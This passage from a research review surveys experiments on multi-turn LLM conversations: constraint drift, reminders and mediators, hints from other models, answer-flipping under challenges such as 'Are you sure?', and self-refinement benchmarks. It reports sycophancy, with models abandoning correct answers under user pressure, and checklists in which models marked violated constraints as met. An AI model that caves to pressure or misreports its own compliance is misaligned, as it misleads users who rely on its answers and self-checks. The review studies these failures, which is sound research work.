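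The rate measures how often proposals break the rules, not how much they drift. When Opus scored a sample of Flash-Lite's runs round by round, 42% were already non-compliant in round 1, before the user had asked for any improvements. That share rose to 79% in round 2 and 87% by round 5.

None of this fits literal forgetting, since even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. The probes can't rule out a weaker kind of forgetting, in which a model can recite a constraint when asked but gives it little weight while writing something else. If that were the whole problem, restating the constraints should fix it.

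### What the checkpoints achieved

The checkpoints lowered the knows-but-violates rate for some models. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. Proposals that hit a length limit account for part of Sonnet's remaining rate. Among its complete proposals, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20. The checkpoints made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and none to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

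The human ratings were also mixed. Proposals stretched or violated 14.0% of constraints with checkpoints, compared with 24.8% under pressure alone. But the share of proposals with at least one clear violation was almost the same, at 35.7% with checkpoints and 36.6% without. Reminders may therefore reduce the number of broken constraints without making a proposal safe to use unchecked.

This comparison probably understates how much a reminder can help a model that has had none. In every condition, the system prompt told models to end each answer with the objective and a checklist of constraints, so they were already restating the brief every round. The checklists were poor at catching mistakes. Across five of the models, the judge found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint. The final checklist listed the constraint in 229 of those cases, marked it as met in 223 and never flagged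 a problem.

Checkpoints also did little to stop proposals from becoming more complicated. Single-answer proposals had an average of 9.7 methodological elements, compared with 14.6 under pressure and 13.7 with checkpoints. All seven models added complexity under pressure, partly because one of the user's messages asked for another component. The system prompt asked for the simplest sufficient design, but repeating that instruction doesn't settle which of the two conflicting instructions the model should follow.

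Constraint adherence and complexity also changed differently across rounds. In the sample scored round by round, Flash-Lite's adherence fell mainly in round 2 and then levelled off. Complexity, averaged over Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4, jumped in round 2 and kept rising until round 5. So whether drift settles can depend on which aspect of the same text one measures.

### Rewriting the request instead of repeating it

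In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses in split conversations to a mismatch between what users say and what models infer. Users leave things out, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would probably want. For instance, if a user adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, the model may take this as approval.

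Their theory separates working out what the user wants from doing it. In simplified form,

chance of success = chance of inferring the right intent × chance of success given that intent

GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% on complete instructions and 48.5% on split ones. If it always infers the right intent from a complete instruction, and a wrong inference always causes failure, then it inferred the right intent in about 53% of the split conversations.

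The proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. One rule is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies.

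| Average score | Complete instruction | Split conversation | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average on complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator recovered about twice as much of the loss as the snowball did in Laban and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues put the shards in a more logical order. They also tested GPT-4o-mini with a summary of the conversation, which raised its score by 1.1 points, and, separately, with a memory system that retrieves stored facts about the user, which raised it by 2.9. They conclude that recalling facts isn't enough, and that the model also needs to know how the user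 wants to apply them.

However, the mediator both clarifies the request and gives the assistant a clean start without the earlier replies, and the second change may account for most of the gain. When Laban and colleagues put the user's shards in one message, with no mediator or learned rules, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4. The recap results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. The recap stated the user's intent in full, so scores should have returned to roughly the level of a clean start, but they stayed well below it.

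In real conversations, joining the user's messages would not always work. A message such as "use the second option" makes no sense without the reply it refers to, but a mediator could fill in the option.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because the user's words don't contain the missing information. That may be true of some real requests, but in these tests the user had supplied everything by the last message. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back their answers during the conversation and to match their own single-message answers at the end. This largely closed the gap, which is evidence against the claim.

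### Which causes a reminder can reach

Reminders work best when the model still has the information it needs but other text has distracted it. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), models answered questions about an image while the conversation filled with misleading descriptions of it, and their accuracy fell sharply over five rounds. When a sixth message told them to look at the image again, accuracy rose substantially for nearly all of them. Reminders may also help in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models' accuracy in following even a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 rounds, though neglect of the old instruction may not be the cause.

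The reminder also has to be accurate, which is harder when the constraints change during the conversation. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B followed 89% of the current constraints in the first round and 65% in the eighth. Asking it to list the current constraints before each answer made it follow them less well. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, because it left out constraints, invented new ones and failed to record which ones the user had withdrawn.

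A correct reminder still leaves the model's old replies in the context. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered constraints well but had trouble tracking values that changed, because its earlier replies still contained the old ones. To measure the influence of old replies, Li and colleagues replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had models answer the last message again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the losses suggest that earlier replies can also contain useful work. Removing them did the most harm on coding tasks.

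Reminders are also unlikely to help much with constraints that are hard for a model to meet. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which gives models many constraints over several messages, 14 models met an average of 37.5% of the individual constraints. Even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check.

Finally, a model can't learn from a reminder whether its draft complies. Flash-Lite could repeat the limit of 10,000 residents and still approve a proposal that listed 1,000. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed the mistake, and a program or solver can make such comparisons without relying on the model's checklist.

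## What happens when a hint is wrong or empty?

A reminder repeats what the user has already asked for. Other messages between rounds add new information, such as a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong, or only doubt, as when a user types "Are you sure?" In Xu and colleagues' theorem, every intermediate step weakens the link between one round's error and the next. In experiments, however, right information usually helps, wrong information usually harms, and the effect of doubt alone varies greatly between models.

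### Three kinds of message after the same answers

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared all three kinds on the same 200 trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of them correctly (59.5%). Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, varying only the user's second message.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers corrupted (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
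|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer seems wrong but offers no other | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |

The empty challenge did almost as much damage as the wrong answer. The ten corruptions after the message that gave a correct answer may mostly be scoring errors. Tran tested a version of that message that also told the model it was wrong, and traced at least 80% of the apparent corruptions to the answer-matching program.

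Asking again without new information fixed only two of the 81 wrong answers by the fifth turn, and a fresh conversation fixed none, so the model probably didn't know these facts. Tran also gave four models a single sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Sentences that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of such persistent errors, while sentences that were on topic but lacked the answer fixed at most 12% and made the models get up to 70% of previously correct answers wrong.

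### A second model's solution

In practice, a hint often comes from another model, and nobody knows in advance whether it is right. The experiment in which Reitich had Mistral and Llama 3.2 exchange worked solutions shows how much the direction of help matters. On one batch of 500 arithmetic problems, the results were:

| | Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions | Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions |
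|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Suppose a receiver with accuracy p adopts a fixed share a of the hints it gets, whether they are right or wrong, and that the helper's accuracy is q. Its new accuracy is then

p + a(q − p)

A receiver that copies blindly gains only if the helper is more accurate than it is. Llama 3.2's loss is consistent with blind copying if it adopted a third of Mistral's solutions. Mistral's gain doesn't quite fit, because Mistral ended up slightly more accurate than Llama 3.2 itself, which blind copying cannot achieve.

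Llama 3.2 also rejected many wrong solutions. If Mistral's worked solutions were as accurate as its independent answers, at least 246 of the 419 problems that Llama 3.2 had solved came with a wrong solution. Llama 3.2 lost only 114 right answers, so it must have kept at least 132 despite a wrong solution. If it had kept all 419 and still made its 32 corrections, its accuracy would have risen to 90.2%. Even a much weaker helper can therefore be useful to a receiver that rejects wrong solutions. Reitich's prompt didn't include an instruction to check the solution, so this experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

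Extra material can also break working programs. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs, written for tasks from MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. All of them had passed their tests. The model broke 28 programs when it received only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also received material that Mistral had written for the task. 83 programs broke only with Mistral's material, and 11 broke only without it. Because every program worked at the start, this comparison doesn't show how many failing programs the same material would have repaired.

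A step can change the outcome without adding any information. For each of 200 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 wrote four candidate answers and Qwen 2.5 chose one. Qwen chose Llama's initial answer 79% of the time when it was listed first, but only 28% of the time after Reitich shuffled the list. After the shuffle, Qwen still chose whichever candidate came first in 67.5% of cases.

Shuffling the candidates lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 79.5% to 77.0%, because a gain on some problems partly offset a loss on others. On the 81 problems where the candidates differed but none improved on the initial answer, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.3%. On the 28 where the initial answer was wrong and at least one alternative was right, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.3%. Putting the initial answer first had favored it whether or not it was correct.

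### Hint quality and the receiver's ability

*Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that used a model's own answers as hints. The program added the previous answer to the question, in the form "The answer is near to 6", and asked again until two answers in a row matched. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on school mathematics problems and from 50.4% to 53.9% on competition problems.

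In a more revealing test, Zheng and colleagues took the first hint from one prompt and had the same model answer with another. The weaker prompt contained example questions with only their answers. The stronger one contained complex examples with full working. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, the results on school mathematics were:

| Prompt used to answer | No hint | First hints 15.9% accurate | First hints 67.0% accurate |
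|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.9% | 16.0% | 60.3% |
| Full working | 67.0% | 65.5% | 71.6% |

With the weaker prompt, accuracy depended almost entirely on the hints, and the model still got some questions wrong after receiving a correct hint. With the stronger prompt, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when 84% of the first hints were wrong. Being able to work out the answer seems to protect a model from bad hints.

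It may also help to include worked examples in which the hint is wrong but the solution still reaches the right answer. With the stronger prompt, accuracy was 68.6% when all the example hints were right, 70.2% when all were wrong, and 71.6% when some were right and some were wrong. These differences are small, but they suggest that a model can learn from a prompt to treat a hint as a suggestion.

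Wrong reasoning in a prompt can reduce accuracy more than a wrong number. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted irrelevant or inaccurate steps into the worked examples at the start of a prompt but kept the examples' final answers correct. On addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with clean examples. It scored 26.6% with the largest number of irrelevant steps, such as a remark about the number of oceans. With the largest number of inaccurate steps, it scored 6.0%, slightly below the 7.2% it scored with no examples.

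Across all the tasks, irrelevant steps in the examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 1.4 to 19.8 points, depending on the task and the amount of noise, and inaccurate steps lowered it by 2.2 to 40.4 points. Asking the model to correct itself did not help, and in base 9 it reduced accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3% even when the examples were clean. A different method worked much better. It gave the model one clean example to compare with the noisy ones, rewrote the noisy ones, and took a vote over several answers. Because the errors were in the examples rather than between rounds, these figures are only indirect evidence about hints in a conversation.

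A later hint can also make up for a poor earlier one. In *HintMR* (2026), a second model supplies hints for each step of a mathematics problem. In one case, a small model received a poor first hint but reached the right answer after seven hints, the same number it needed when a larger model wrote them.

### Newer models and wrong arguments

More recent models differ widely in how well they resist bad advice. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions and, after each right answer, showed them an argument for a wrong option. The message said only that the reasoning supported another choice, without expressing displeasure. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model. The researchers had turned off reasoning modes, which may have made it harder for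 the models to check the arguments.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models gave up fewer of their right answers. The rate fell from 64.3% for the smallest model to 39.3% and then 17.5%. Size was a poor predictor across families, since Llama 3.3 70B gave up 75.8% of its right answers. All seven models were also more likely to give up a right answer when told that they had written the opposing argument themselves in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average, which is a bad sign for loops in which a model reads its own critique.

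When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the receiving model's identity explained 76.7% of the variation in these rates, and the writer's identity explained only 12.0%. The source of a hint may still matter more in other settings, because every argument in this test supported a wrong option, so the sources couldn't differ in accuracy as Mistral and Llama 3.2 did. Another limitation is that a model could get a perfect score by ignoring all arguments, good or bad.

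### When the message contains only doubt

The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, with five ways of questioning an answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. The wording made a large difference, with accuracy falling 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

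All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, and changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested the same idea on newer models with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Each pair of numbers below shows answers corrected, then answers corrupted.

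| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

Corrections ranged only from 6 to 18, while corruptions ranged from 2 to 93. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the mild question but less than a quarter after the blunt contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more right answers after the blunt contradiction than after the mild question.

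A single wording is therefore a poor test of how a model responds to doubt. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same problem in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked for moral judgments and compared each challenged conversation with an identical one without the challenge. In the ten models they ranked, susceptibility to a stated opposing opinion was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to a challenge that offered no alternative. GPT-5 mini, for example, changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5.

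An opposing opinion swayed the models more when they were uncertain. Its effect was about 40 points larger on cases where a model's repeated verdicts were divided than on cases where they always agreed.

Moral judgments have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge, and in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six civil challenges. When it showed its working under those four challenges, it ended with the right answer 85% to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave in without showing any working. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

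An empty challenge can help if it leads the model to redo the problem, which requires room for a longer reply. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varied how much small open models could write in reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and corrupted 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and corrupted 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

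The challenge may not have caused that gain. The models had to give their first answers without writing out any reasoning, so the second round was their first chance to work through the problem. Lee didn't test what would have happened if they had been given the same room to reason without a challenge. Even so, the result suggests that the FlipFlop experiment, which limited replies to 200 tokens, may have underestimated how many mistakes its models could correct.

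Making a model less willing to change its answers can also keep it from correcting wrong ones. Lee had Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning and altered its internal activity to discourage it from abandoning right answers. At the strongest setting, the corruption rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

### What a wrong hint does to the theorem

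For hints that propose an answer, the correction and corruption rates each have two parts. If a model changes its answers only when it accepts a hint, then

c = share of hints that are right when the receiver is wrong × share of those it accepts

k = share of hints that are wrong when the receiver is right × share of those it accepts

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and receives hints that are right 60% of the time, whether or not its own answer is right. If it accepts 90% of both right and wrong hints, they correct 54% of its wrong answers (c = 0.54) and spoil 36% of its right ones (k = 0.36), so its accuracy falls to 62%. If it accepts only 10% of the wrong hints, k drops to 0.04 and its accuracy rises to 87.6%. A model can therefore gain from a helper less accurate than itself if it rejects enough of the wrong hints, but if it can't tell right hints from wrong ones, it needs a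 more accurate helper.

One might expect wrong hints to break Theorem 6.4's assumption that a hint lowers the propagation factor. Tran's results show a different problem. With γ = 1 − c − k and η = k, as before, they give:

| Message | Propagation factor γ | Local error η | Error before | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0.96 | 0.04 | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| Correct answer | 0.21 | 0.08 | 40.5% | 17.0% |
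| Wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.65 | 40.5% | 78.5% |
| Doubt only | 0.26 | 0.60 | 40.5% | 70.0% |

Compared with asking again, all three other messages greatly reduce γ, the share of error that carries over. The wrong answer therefore qualifies as a good hint under the theorem, even though it nearly doubles the error. As in the earlier example of a harsher critique, the local error rises as γ falls, here from 0.04 to 0.65, and the theorem doesn't account for that rise.

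If every round brought a similar wrong answer and the rates stayed constant, the error would settle within a few rounds, at about 98%.

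## Does a model's own critique improve its work over rounds?

A model's critique of its own output guides the next round like a hint, but adds no outside information. Early experiments with self-critique reported large gains, but later ones attributed much of the improvement to access to the correct answers and to weak initial prompts. Self-critique helps with some tasks, mainly those where the model can easily check its output against stated criteria. On reasoning problems, the gains are usually small, and some models become much less accurate.

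### The first results

In *Self-Refine*, a model criticises and rewrites its own output up to four times. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier versions and their feedback. The examples in the feedback prompt identify a specific fault and suggest a remedy. In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model criticised this as slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version used.

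Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by an average of about 19 points. GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What the score measures | First output | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
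| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | Share of concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School mathematics | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The gain in conversation is less dramatic than it looks. Each model's two scores on this task add up to 100, as they would if they were shares of the same head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4's gain of 49.2 points therefore means that judges preferred the refined reply about three times out of four, compared with the half expected if refinement had made no difference.

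In mathematics, self-refinement barely improved the model's answers because its feedback rarely pointed out errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. At least three quarters of the wrong answers must therefore have received that feedback. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

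Written feedback helped more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. When it had to make code faster, the three scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so asking for another version without feedback achieved part of the gain.

Early rounds usually helped most. In the task with given concepts, average scores rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three refinements. Each refinement added about half as much as the one before, and at that pace the score would level off at about 53. Acronyms did not improve steadily, because a new version could be better in one respect and worse in another. The model therefore scored each quality separately, and the loop used those scores to select a version.

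### Known answers, weak first prompts and unequal costs

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that three features of the early experiments had made self-correction look better than it was. One was that correction stopped once an answer matched the known correct answer, so right answers were never revised. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds of correction.

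Guessing could account for nearly all of that gain. The questions have five options each, so a program that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would have reached 87.9%. Without the known answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of correction and was 41.8% after two.

GPT-4 showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. On 200 school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with known answers, but without them it fell to 91.5% and then 89.0%. The first drop was a net loss of 8 right answers, and Reitich showed that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Reitich also points out that with known answers GPT-4 could not make a right answer wrong, so it must have corrected exactly 4. If it also corrected 4 without known answers, it made 12 right answers wrong.

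The first prompt also mattered. In *Self-Refine*'s task with the given concepts, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them. The feedback step pointed out any that were missing, and ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-refinement then reduced this to 75.1%. The apparent benefit of critique therefore came largely from making the instructions clear.

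The third problem was the amount of computation. A critique loop generates several responses, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number. Huang and colleagues tested this on a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, this method reached 83.0% on school mathematics, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers, with no critique, reached 88.2%.

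Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems across the research published up to May 2024. In some experiments on removing harmful content, for example, the first prompt did not request harmless text. Some of *Self-Refine*'s first prompts contained examples that did not match the task. Kamoi and colleagues consider a start fair if the first answer could draw on all the information available to the correction step. By that standard, they found no major study in which a prompted model's own feedback had improved its answers on general tasks.

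These experiments used models that are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The three problems still matter because a newer benchmark can have any of them.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Kamoi and colleagues found exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians who were born in New York, the list may contain mistakes, but the model can check the names one at a time, and each check is an easier question than the original. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Finding the right combination can be hard, but checking one takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

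Mathematics problems usually lack this advantage. To check whether Christina should spend $18 or $24 on gift bags, a model has to work out again what the figure of 0.75 bags per guest accounts for, and it may repeat its mistake.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) similarly divides *Self-Refine*'s results into large gains on tasks that depend on preference and modest gains on reasoning. One likely reason is that preference tasks are easier to check. Huang and colleagues suggest that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate but struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. Revision is also less risky on preference tasks, because many different replies can be good, while a mathematics problem has one right answer that a revision can replace with a wrong one.

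Other researchers argued that the negative results came from poor technique. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) identifies two conditions for success: a temperature of zero and a prompt that does not suggest the answer is wrong. But Huang and colleagues had already met both conditions in some of their tests. They ran GPT-4 Turbo at temperature zero and told it to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round of self-correction, then rose to 90.0% after the second. With the best of three prompts, it ended at 91.0%, which is one fewer correct answer out of 200 than at the start. The two conditions may prevent most of the loss in accuracy, but they did not improve accuracy in these tests.

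*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also reported gains, with performance improving over several rounds of questions and answers before levelling off. This is compatible with the losses reported elsewhere, because accuracy can level off above or below its starting point.

### Why models overturn right answers

To find out why revision fails, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, gave models 3,270 yes/no questions at temperature zero and then wrote "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They reported accuracy and the share of right answers that each model overturned. The share of wrong answers it changed follows from those figures:

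| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

All four models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they chose which answers to change better than chance. o1-preview and GPT-4o were 2.5 to 3 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But given their starting accuracy, they needed to be more than 5 times as likely to keep their accuracy from falling.

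Llama 3.1 8B changed most of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The rates at which it turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right add up to more than 1, which is unusual and makes accuracy overshoot its long-run value. If these rates held, accuracy would fall from 69.6% to 49.2%, rise to 54.6%, and settle at about 53%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did not keep changing its answers at the first-round rates. In ten-round conversations, it changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions, compared with about 6% if those rates had held. Its answers became less stable as the conversation grew, perhaps because of the repeated doubt or because its earlier changes remained visible.

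Zhang and colleagues tracked Llama 3 8B's confidence in the right answer across its layers and found almost the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." The model seems to have processed the question as a denial, which may be why a neutrally worded prompt alone did not solve the problem.

The researchers also removed parts of the conversation and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. The request to revise usually had the most influence when a model abandoned a right answer, while the original question mattered more when it kept the answer. They therefore repeated the question after the request, which reduced GPT-4o's corruption rate from 11.3% to 6.0% and almost eliminated its loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers were less stable, improved much less and still changed 52.8% of its right answers.

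On longer tasks, the models had more ways to turn a success into a failure. In a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of tasks at first but only 14.2% after reviewing its attempt and trying again. In one task, the model first succeeded in putting two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. After reviewing that attempt, it tried to save effort by picking up both at once, which the simulation did not allow. In other runs, models wrote more and more planning steps without acting. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote an average of 15.4 planning steps in failed runs and 5.3 in successful ones.

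Revision lowered scores less when models answered questions using several documents. GPT-4o lost 2 points, and o1-mini's accuracy stayed at 66%. In programming, GPT-4o's score fell from 79.4% to 72.6%.

### Twelve rounds of requests to improve

Most of these experiments stopped after one or two revisions. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran twelve rounds with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models worked on 50 tasks in each of three fields: scientific ideas, data-science code and very hard mathematics. Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", while others named a goal, such as faster code or more detail in each step of a proof. The models did not write a separate critique, so they had to find any faults while writing the new version.

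Code deteriorated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of the tests in the first round, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. When requests were vague, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

However, after the first round the models received only their latest output and the request to improve it, not the original task, so they could not check which results the tests required. Part of the collapse is therefore the same kind of drift as in translation chains that start each round from the latest version. A coding assistant that keeps the task in its context should do better, though Javaji and colleagues did not test this.

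In mathematics, accuracy rose even when the models could not see the original problem. Averaged across the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the twelve rounds, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. The results depended strongly on the wording of the request. Claude finished at 76% and Llama at 82% when they had to elaborate on each step, but accuracy often stayed below 20% when they had to find an alternative method.

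It would be surprising if a small model really overtook Claude Sonnet 4 on problems of this difficulty. The grader was a Gemini model that saw all twelve answers together with the correct solution, and it may have given too much credit to long explanations. A program that compared only the final answers would be a better test. If the gains are real, they may occur because elaboration gives a model room to redo its work, much as extra space for a reply helped Qwen3-4B correct more answers in Lee's experiment.

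Specific requests mostly had the intended effect when the task was to generate scientific ideas, which have no right answer. When the request was for more practical ideas, Claude's feasibility scores were nearly perfect by the eighth round. When it was for more novelty, originality rose in the early rounds but feasibility fell later. Llama 3.1 8B mainly produced more text. When asked for novelty, it wrote a last version over 16 times as long as its first, but less than 9% of the phrases in that version were new to the conversation.

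### Newer benchmarks

Strong models may have little left to correct on easy tests. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. The 34 models had five rounds, and in each they could revise their answer or stop.

Most models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 31.3%, and gained 1.8 points over the five rounds. GPT-5 scored 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Low starting scores should have made gains easier. At 30% accuracy, wrong items outnumber right ones by more than two to one, so these models could have spoiled right items at twice the rate they fixed wrong ones and still improved.

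The models revised well when told what to change. When the user listed the checklist items that an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding what needs correction.

But the checklists came from grading schemes and reference answers that the models had not seen. A marker might expect a law essay to discuss a particular exception even though the question does not ask for it. The benchmark therefore also measures how well a model can guess what a marker wants. Self-critique did noticeably improve the results of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in law, and of Claude Sonnet 4 on the 2024 problems of a US mathematics competition.

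*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable result. It compared several methods on about 100 questions from each of several tests and averaged the scores across models. The table shows results for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, *Self-Refine*'s loop, and Reflexion, which was designed to use outside tools but was run here without them.

| Test | Direct answer | Step-by-step | Self-refinement | Reflexion without tools |
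|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 80.8 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 69.5 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA) | 61.2 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 81.8 | 65.0 |

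Self-refinement beat the direct answer on all six tests. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but this gain is also the hardest to interpret. Direct answers scored 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's usual four options. Many of them may have failed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as the wrong format, which a second round could fix without any better understanding of the science.

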